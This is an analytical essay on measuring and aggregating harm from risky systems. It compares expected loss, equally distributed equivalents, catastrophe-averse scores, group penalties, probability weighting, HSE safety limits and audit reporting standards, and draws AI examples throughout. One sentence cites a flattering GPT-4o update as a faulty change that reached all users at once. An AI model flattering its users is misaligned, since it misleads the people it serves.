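Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend the theorem to linked risks. In their main example, two people face eight equally likely outcomes. The first person dies in four of them and the second in two, and the risks are independent. A change of policy then gives both people a risk of 3/8. The effect on the number of deaths depends on which outcomes they die in:

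| | Individual risks | Both die | One dies | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4/8 and 2/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| After: die together in one outcome | 3/8 and 3/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| After: never die together | 3/8 and 3/8 | 0 | 6/8 | 2/8 |
| After: always die together | 3/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 5/8 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in every row. Equalising the risks can leave the distribution of deaths unchanged, or make it less catastrophic or much more catastrophic. If the two risks had stayed independent, the probability of two deaths would have risen slightly, from 8/64 to 9/64, as Keeney's theorem implies.

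Bernard and colleagues also work out when the conflict remains. For two people whose risks have a correlation of $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both die}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Equalising the risks provably makes the outcome more catastrophic whenever the correlation stays the same or rises. It can be harmless only if the correlation falls far enough, which in the example means from zero to about −0.07 or lower.

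With more than two people, knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough to tell how a transfer of risk changes the probability that everyone dies. Bernard and colleagues construct a three-person case in which every pair is uncorrelated both before and after the transfer. The transfer raises the variance of the number of deaths but lowers the probability that all three die from 1/8 to zero.

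In a hurricane example from Gajdos and colleagues, a government can equalise risks without making disaster any worse. A storm may destroy one of two cities with 50 residents each, but it can't hit both. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on protecting one city and leave the other fully exposed, or it can share the money so that everyone's risk is equal, which is fairer. Either way, the probability that 50 people die is the same, and there is no chance that all 100 do.

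AI may often make people's risks more equal while making it more likely that many people are harmed at once. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which could make bad drivers nearly as safe as good ones. It would also give every car the same software, so a single bug could make them all crash on the same day. A widely used AI model carries a similar risk because all its users can receive the same faulty update at once, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

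### How judging outcomes can favour disaster

If measures based on individual risks can't tell B from D, an obvious remedy is to look at what happens to people in each outcome. Fleurbaey gives a strong argument for doing so, using an example in which climate change will take one of two forms. One would help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, and the other would do the reverse. Both would make the distribution of wellbeing much worse than it is now. But each person might gain or lose, so their expected wellbeing may not fall. Someone who looks only at individual prospects could therefore call the change harmless, even though it is certain to be bad.

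Fleurbaey therefore calculates the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) separately for each outcome, then averages the results, weighted by probability, to get the expected EDE. Unlike an EDE of individual risks, the expected EDE starts with the columns of the harm table, which represent outcomes.

For the four systems, we can score harm as 1 and no harm as 0, and use the Kolm-Pollak form with $k$ set to 5. If a share $x$ of people come to harm in some outcome, the EDE for that outcome is

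$$\frac{1}{5}\ln\left(1 + x(e^5-1)\right)$$

System B harms about 2 percent of people, which gives an expected EDE of about 0.27. System D has a 2 percent chance of disaster. Its EDE is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected EDE is 0.02. By this measure, D is much better than B.

The reason is that System D harms either everyone or no one, so there is never any inequality to penalise. System B always leaves a few people much worse off than the rest. Changing $k$ would not reverse the ranking, because any inequality aversion makes a scattered harm score worse than its average. With $k$ at 5, the measure would even rate a 25 percent chance of harming everyone as better than System B, although that would mean 250 expected victims instead of 20.

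Fleurbaey defends this implication. If everyone is certain to share the same fate, the population is in the position of a single person taking a risk, and Fleurbaey thinks a society should respect what all its members would choose for themselves. On this view, the 2 percent risk each person faces is all that matters in evaluating System D. The measure also gives priority to hazards that are certain to kill somebody, which Fleurbaey finds especially intuitive.

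The second point is more persuasive than the first. Many people would feel a special duty to prevent a death that is bound to happen. But most of them would think a government reckless if it accepted a one in four chance of losing everyone to avoid the near certainty of losing about 20 people, even if it argued that all its citizens would share the same fate.

There is also the technical difficulty, which Fleurbaey acknowledges, that the ranking can depend on people whom neither choice affects. Adding 1,000 people who are safe whatever happens lowers the expected EDE for System B to about 0.18. It lowers the score for the 25 percent chance of disaster only to about 0.22, because the disaster now creates inequality between the victims and the bystanders. This reverses the ranking, although nothing has changed for anyone at risk. An analyst would therefore have to decide who belongs in the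 population, including whether to count people who have already died.

### Scoring the square of the number harmed

An analyst who wants D to count as worse than B can give more weight to each additional victim. One simple way is to square the number harmed in each outcome and average the squares. The result is the square of the expected number plus the variance:

| System | Expected victims | Variance | Expected EDE | Expected square |
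|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concentrated harm | 20 | 12 | 0.27 | 412 |
| B: scattered harm | 20 | 19.6 | 0.27 | 419.6 |
| C: heavy harm to everyone | 400 | 240 | 0.82 | 160,240 |
| D: rare shared disaster | 20 | 19,600 | 0.02 | 20,000 |

The expected square for D is about 48 times that for B. A system certain to harm 141 people would have nearly the same score as D, although D has only 20 expected victims.

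The score ranks A slightly above B, as Keeney's theorem implies. It doesn't include who is harmed, so it can't reflect the 40 percent risk that members of S face. The expected EDE has the same limitation and is almost equal for A and B.

Squaring is also an arbitrary choice. Using the fifth power instead would rank D as worse than C, even though C has twenty times as many expected victims.

Adler and colleagues found that none of the measures they examined satisfied both risk equity and catastrophe aversion. Transforming the total wellbeing in each outcome can produce catastrophe aversion if the transformation gives each further loss more weight than the last, which Fleurbaey's does not. But no transformation of this kind makes the measure prefer equal individual risks, because the measure still depends only on the total within each outcome.

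This is a limitation of those measures, not of the systems. A system that always harmed exactly 20 people, chosen at random from the 1,000, would give everyone an equal risk of 0.02 with a variance of zero. Bernard and colleagues show that, for given individual risks, an arrangement like this is the least catastrophic possible and one like D is the most catastrophic. It rules out disaster completely, but 20 people are certain to be harmed.

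### What people say they prefer

Most surveys have found that people do not fear a single large disaster more than the same number of deaths spread out. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices involving lives. Thirteen pointed to catastrophe acceptance, which is a preference for the riskier distribution of deaths. Three pointed to catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed.

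In one study of 222 people, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident on the London Underground, while 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. In another, more than 70 percent of several hundred students preferred to reduce accidents that kill one person rather than accidents that kill 300, although reducing the large accidents would have prevented more deaths on average. A third study, on road accidents, estimated that people's concern grows with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. At that rate, an accident that kills 100 people causes as much concern as about 48 accidents that kill one person each.

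Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) were an early exception. They tested Keeney's ideas in a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, asking people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each member. The second option has a 26 percent chance of killing two or more people and a 37 percent chance of killing nobody. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 participants approved of the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

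Some of the apparent acceptance of catastrophe may be a concern for fairness. Keller and Sarin also asked 53 participants how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. One option gave everyone the same dose and a 10 percent risk of death. The other gave all the serum to 50 northerners, which left them with a 5 percent risk and the 50 southerners with a 15 percent risk. All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence for catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the variance rises only from 8.75 to 9, and it is hard to believe that anyone chose equal doses for that reason. Participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly.

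The wording of the question also affects which option people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save exactly 200 of them, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the question described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of people chose the certain result, but when it described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. In a later version that gave both descriptions, 43 percent chose the certain result.

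The type of hazard may also matter. A study that asked about nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, and so did a study of 22 senior French officials. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents because they have little control over them, whereas road accidents are familiar. Some participants in the study of road accidents said the authorities were to blame for many small accidents but that a rare large one was random.

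These surveys are weak evidence about global catastrophe. All the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People who would rather prevent 300 separate deaths than one crash that kills 300 may think differently about the loss of a country or of humanity. Other research suggests that people become less sensitive to each further death as the numbers grow, which could make them neglect a very large disaster even if they don't believe, on reflection, that it matters less.

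### Should a society be averse to catastrophe?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein believes that governments neglect unlikely disasters that would kill enormous numbers of people. Rheinberger and Treich report that he compared three problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein worries that governments may give the first the lowest priority. He argues that they should give it the highest, because losing 200 million people would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200.

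A much smaller case from the economist Thomas Schelling supports the opposite view. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's risk is 1 in 4 whether they fly together or separately. If each takes a different plane, one is certain to die and the other three will grieve. Schelling thought the family should fly together, since they would then probably all live, and if they died, almost nobody would be left to suffer the loss.

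These examples differ mainly in what happens to the survivors. The loss of 200 million people could bring down the hospitals, courts and food supplies that everyone else depends on, whereas the loss of a family would not. An analyst could include the harm to survivors in the harm table along with the deaths. If the disaster under System D also harmed 9,000 people in later generations, System D would have 200 expected victims, ten times as many as System B. An ordinary expected-loss figure would then show the difference without a special penalty for catastrophe.

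Fleurbaey argues that catastrophe avoidance seems attractive only because we imagine that a disaster for one generation would endanger the next, and a complete table would already include future people. But the model assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that harms them or is some other kind of loss.

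The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to put a price on human extinction in the year 2100. He assumed a population of 12 billion and valued each life at $28 million, for a total of $336 quadrillion. He set the value per life high to reflect the horror of everyone dying; US environmental regulators were using about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. At Posner's total, even a one in a million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $336 billion. Other writers have called his figure far too low because it leaves out the value of humanity's future.

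Once an analyst has counted every kind of harm, it is less clear that deaths are worse when they happen together, because each victim loses the same amount either way. Rheinberger and Treich do not decide whether a society should be averse to catastrophe, but they note that such aversion can conflict with distributing risk fairly.

Gajdos and colleagues describe four passengers on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots, which saves two people and leaves two to drown, or let all four aboard, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone dies. Each passenger has a 50 percent risk of dying either way. The lottery is better by the expected square of the number of deaths, at 4 against 8, but the crowded lifeboat is better by the expected EDE, at 0.50 against 0.86. Gajdos and colleagues think either choice is reasonable, depending on whether one cares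 more about avoiding a catastrophe or about sharing a common fate. If these were the last four people alive, though, only the lottery would be certain to leave any survivors.

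## Penalties, limits and several figures side by side

An analyst who wants to keep counting victims but also protect small groups can add a penalty to the total. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes such a measure for comparing policies, including the decisions of AI systems.

### From one person's harm to society's

They start with one person and no uncertainty. Harm is the amount by which the outcome falls short of a default, which is the level that person could reasonably expect. Write $u$ for the value of the actual outcome, $u'$ for the value of an outcome that a different action would have produced, and $d$ for the default. If the action caused the outcome, the harm is

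$$\max(0,\ \min(d, u') - u)$$

Their example is a restaurant where people normally tip 20 percent. If Alice's bill is $100 and she has $30 in cash, any tip of $20 or more does not harm the waiter. If she has only $5, giving all of it does no harm either, because she has no better action available.

How much harm an option does depends on the default it is compared with. Suppose a patient can either stay on a medication that controls an illness without curing it or have an operation that will probably cure it but might be fatal. If the default is full health, staying on the medication is harmful, and surgery does less expected harm as long as the risk of death is small. If the default is the patient's present condition, the medication does no harm and surgery does some expected harm. Similarly, a chatbot that has always served everyone badly does no harm if the analyst sets the default at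 its usual quality.

The next steps are to weight each harm by its probability, which gives each person's expected harm $r_i$, and to add up the results. The analyst also lists the groups that a policy should not single out. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than $\beta$, the measure adds a penalty $\alpha$:

$$\sum_i r_i + \alpha \quad \text{if } L_g - L > \beta \text{ for some listed group } g$$

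Otherwise the score is just the sum.

Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Beckers and colleagues think we would feel quite differently about it if the victims all came from one identifiable community, such as poor African Americans, than if they were chosen at random. The total is 1,000 and the average is 0.01 in both cases. If the victims are chosen at random, every community has an expected average of 0.01, so there is no penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty applies if all the victims belong to a community of 5,000, where the average is 0.20, but not if they belong to a community of 20,000, where the average is 0.05.

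For the running example, we can divide the total by 1,000, list S and M as the groups, and set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1:

| System | Expected loss | Largest excess over the average | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concentrated harm | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| B: scattered harm | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| C: heavy harm to everyone | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| D: rare shared disaster | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

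The measure ranks B above A and A above C, which neither expected loss nor the gap can do alone. A penalty of 0.1 per head counts the same as 100 extra victims, so System A scores the same as a system that exposes everyone to a risk of 0.12.

### Where the penalty fails

Like worst-group loss, the penalty depends on someone listing the right groups. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people. Among 1,000 people there are more than 8 trillion such sets. A single person also counts as a set, and no set's average risk can exceed that of its most exposed member, so it is enough to check whether any one person's risk is too high. That requires an estimate of each person's risk.

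The penalty also applies all at once. If the risk in S were 0.105 and M were safe, the excess would be just under 0.1 and the score would be 0.005. Raising the risk in S to 0.106 would add only 0.05 expected victims, but it would push the excess past 0.1 and the score would jump to 0.105. The penalty doesn't grow after that, so the score would be only 0.15 even if every member of S were certain to be harmed.

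Near the threshold, levelling down can improve the score. Suppose the risk is 0.12 in S and zero in M, which gives a score of 0.106. An operator who raised the risk in M to 0.015 would help nobody and add about 14 expected victims. But the change would also raise the average enough to bring the excess in S over that average just below 0.1. This would remove the penalty and lower the score to 0.020.

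The penalty doesn't affect the ranking if every option triggers it, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an alternative to System A might halve the risk in S to 0.20 and expose M to a risk of 0.011. Both systems incur the penalty, so the measure ranks System A slightly higher because it has 20 expected victims and the alternative has 20.45.

The measure also gives B and D the same score, as any sum of individual risks does. Adding a catastrophe-averse score would distinguish them, but the analyst would then have to choose another weight.

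### Weighting small probabilities

Beckers and colleagues also let the analyst replace each probability with a weighted one. They take the idea from Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, who use it to explain why people may prefer one way of sharing out a risk to another with the same expected number of victims. Psychologists have found that people often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for this is

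$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and lower values distort the probabilities more. The perceived harm of a policy is the sum of $w(r_i)$ over everyone.

Beckers and colleagues introduce the method by noting that people find it especially troubling to single out one certain victim. They write that Heidari and colleagues suggest weighting as a way around such problems. To see whether it works, suppose one of 100 people must be harmed, and we can divide the risk equally among as many of them as we like. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the results are

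| People sharing the risk | Each person's risk | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 11.7 |

Overweighting small risks usually favours concentrating harm. A lottery among all 100 people looks almost twelve times worse than one certain victim, although many people would consider it the fairest option. A coin toss between two people is an exception and looks better than one certain victim. In the running example, the perceived harm is 19 for System A and 138 for System B. By this standard, the best way to distribute 20 expected victims would be to expose 26 people to a 77 percent risk.

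This agrees with Heidari and colleagues' proof that, with this formula, the perceived harm from one expected victim is always lowest when two people each face a 50 percent risk. More generally, the arrangement with the least perceived harm exposes a limited number of people, however large the population is. Their theory explains a dislike of harming someone for certain only when the alternative is to share the risk among a few people, so Beckers and colleagues' introduction overstates how much weighting helps small groups.

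Heidari and colleagues call their work "purely interpretive" and do not recommend the distributions it favours. In one of their examples, the US military draft, men were once eligible from 18 to 26 without knowing whether the army would call them up. The government later ranked the age groups, with 20-year-olds first, which concentrated the risk and reduced the uncertainty for everyone else. An analyst can record worry in the harm table because it is a real harm, which is a better reason to count it than people's general tendency to misjudge probabilities.

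Weighting can also make harm count for less. In an invented example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car has a 1 in 1 million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 percent of the limit. Most people prefer the faster car, and the measure gives the same result if it treats such small probabilities as zero. But over a billion trips, the faster setting would kill about 500 more people. The same treatment could give System B a score of zero despite its 20 expected victims.

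Another problem is that the score can depend on how finely the analyst describes the situations in which a person might be harmed. This happens when the weights apply to the probability of each situation, as in Beckers and colleagues, rather than to the person's overall risk, as in Heidari and colleagues. A risk of 0.02 contributes 0.14 if it comes from one situation and 0.23 if the analyst splits that situation into two equally likely ones. With the full harm table, System B would score far worse than System D only because its harm is spread over so many columns.

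The conference version, *Quantifying Harm* (2023), says it would clearly be wrong to assume that people always overweight small risks. It suggests that people may reasonably accept more risk from activities they regard as part of normal life, such as driving. It also leaves open how well the group penalty matches people's views about fairness.

### Separate limits

A regulator can set a separate limit for each concern instead of combining them in one score. For example, it could require an expected loss of at most 0.05, a risk of at most 0.10 for each person, and at most a 1 percent chance of harming more than 100 people.

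| System | Expected loss | Individual risk | Large disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: concentrated harm | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B: scattered harm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C: heavy harm to everyone | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D: rare shared disaster | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only System B passes all three. System A's low expected loss can't make up for the risk in S, although it could if the regulator added the figures together.

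British industrial safety regulation works partly in this way. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out the approach of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. The approach combines an equity criterion, which gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, with a utility criterion, which compares costs and benefits, and another criterion on the use of up-to-date safety technology. As a guideline, a yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for most workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A yearly risk below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable.

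HSE sets a separate limit for large accidents. If a single industrial activity could kill 50 or more people at once, the chance of this should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit adds nothing when a disaster would kill every member of the public exposed to it, as in System D, because the limit on each person's risk, 1 in 10,000 a year, is stricter. It matters when a disaster would kill only some of those exposed. Suppose a railway carries dangerous chemicals past 100 towns, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills all 1,000 residents of one town, with each town equally likely. Each resident's risk is only 1 in 100,000 a year, but the chance of a large accident is five times the limit.

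Neither limit caps the total number of deaths. If a million people each faced an independent risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, about 50 would die every year, but neither limit would be breached. HSE deals with this by requiring companies to keep reducing risks that fall between the limits, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, values preventing one death at about £1 million. Near the unacceptable level, a company can refuse a safety measure as too expensive only if it costs at least ten times that much per death prevented. Near the broadly acceptable level, the multiple may be as low as one or two. The higher multiple gives extra weight to people at high risk, much as inequality aversion does in an EDE.

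Under the guidance, inspectors should consider individual risk and the risk of large accidents separately, and require a measure if either justifies it. A company therefore can't choose whichever figure looks better. It must also count risks it transfers to other people. If it stores a chemical in drums instead of a large tank, the neighbours may be safer, but the workers who change the drums face more danger.

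HSE says that its individual limits "rarely bite", and gives a death rate of 1 in 21,438 for construction workers in 1999/2000. That rate is an average for the whole industry, so up to 4.7 percent of workers could have faced a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the rest had faced none. HSE recognises this kind of problem in its discussion of domestic gas. The average risk of death was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk, so HSE targeted enforcement at those cases.

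Assessing every individual is impractical, so HSE usually estimates the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who lives closest to a plant. An AI developer could do the same for, say, a teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every night, but somebody would still have to think of the right hypothetical person.

The government is reconsidering how to apply the framework to nuclear power. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) reports a plan for an independent expert panel to review how the industry and its regulators interpret the framework. The panel's conclusions will inform the nuclear regulator's updated safety principles, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*.

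### A minimum for every group

A regulator could also require a minimum level of service for every group, such as an error rate of at most 10 percent. Unlike a limit on the gap between groups, this would rule out a system that served everyone equally badly, and a developer could not meet the requirement by making a better-served group worse off.

A minimum still allows some levelling down, because a system with error rates of 2 and 9 percent would continue to pass if both rose to 10 percent. The regulator could prevent this by also requiring developers to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, as HSE does.

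The standard may also be impossible to meet for one group. In the earlier example of a medical test, no model could get the error rate for group Y below 25 percent. A strict limit of 20 percent would keep the model from everyone, including patients in Y who might have no better way to get a diagnosis. HSE raises a similar objection to relying only on equal protection. It says this can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases and to benefits at disproportionate cost.

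A minimum is hard to verify for small groups. Even if a system makes no errors for a group, a tester needs 29 cases to rule out an error rate of 10 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If a group has only ten test cases, the regulator must decide whether the system passes until someone finds a problem or fails until the developer collects more data. Passing it by default favours the developer over the group, but failing it by default may delay a useful service.

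### What an audit should report

A less demanding rule would require developers who report a gap to also report overall accuracy and the result for the worst-off group. This would have distinguished the two earlier proposals with the same average harm and the same gap, because the worst-off group's harm rate was 30 percent under one and 28 percent under the other. With three groups of known size, a reader could work out every group's rate from these figures, but with four or more, the middle groups' rates could still be hidden.

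Tomar, whose census audit found levelling down, proposes a fuller standard with nine fields:

| Field | What the auditor should state |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Every method the audit could have recommended |
| Selection rule | How the audit chooses between them, including any limit on lost accuracy and how it breaks ties |
| Duplicates | Which candidates make identical predictions |
| Rerun baseline | How much the results change with a different random seed |
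| Missing labels | How many people have no recorded race or sex |
| Reason for missing labels | Whether labels are missing at random or more often for some groups |
| Combined groups | Gaps between combined groups, next to the gaps for race and sex alone |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group, next to accuracy for everyone |
| Worst-served group | Which group it is, and how often this changes between runs |

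A rerun baseline can change how a figure looks. When Tomar kept all the demographic labels and reran the audit with another seed, the recommended method changed in 53.8 percent of comparisons. When Tomar hid some or all of the labels, the recommended method changed in 37.3 percent. Without the baseline, the 37.3 percent figure would make missing labels seem like a serious problem.

Duplicate models can also make a recommendation seem to change more often than it does. With no labels at all, the recommendation changed 60.2 percent of the time. But two of the fairness methods then produced exactly the same results as ordinary training, and the audit broke ties alphabetically, so many of the changes were between different names for the same model. Counting identical models once reduced the figure to 43.7 percent.

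Most of this requires only one extra run and some calculations on data the auditor already has. New York City's audit law already covers some of it, including the number of people with unknown demographics. However, the city's rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2 percent of the data, and Tomar's own audit left out groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Tomar wants auditors to disclose such cut-offs, so readers would know that some groups are missing but not how those groups fared.

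The standard would help readers detect concentrated harm and levelling down if the audit included the right groups. It has no field for harm from correct predictions, or for the chance that many people will be harmed at once. Tomar has not yet tested it with the regulators and procurement officials who would use it.

### One score or several

A single score ranks every system, which helps someone who has to choose between many. But it hides the trade-offs behind the ranking. With the penalty, System A scores the same as a system that exposes everyone to a risk of 0.12. A reader who sees only the score would not know that System A has 20 expected victims and the other system has 120, or that System A puts 50 people at much greater risk.

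Several figures show this immediately, and sometimes they are also enough to choose a system. System B is at least as good as the other three on expected loss, worst-group loss and the chance of a large disaster, so anyone who cares only about those figures can choose B without weighing one against another. A and D have the same expected loss, but A is worse for its worst-off group and D is more likely to harm hundreds of people at once, so anyone choosing between them still has to decide which matters more.

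If nobody makes that decision in advance, the company reporting the results may make it by choosing which ones to emphasise. Suppose two products are equally good, and each of five independent measures is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that at least one measure favours a given product is 31 in 32, or about 97 percent, so its maker will almost always have a favourable result to advertise.

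A company can similarly abuse a single score if it can choose the formula afterwards. System A scores better than a uniform risk of 0.05 if $\alpha$ is below 0.03, and worse if $\alpha$ is above 0.03.

A developer can publish the separate figures and a combined score together. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, calculates an average for each of four kinds of harm, then applies weights that reflect a policy choice. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply different ones to the same four averages.

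A company that publishes every figure can still promote its best one, but readers can check the others. Fixing the measures, weights and limits before testing would give stronger protection. But if the company sets them itself, it can choose limits it already expects to meet.
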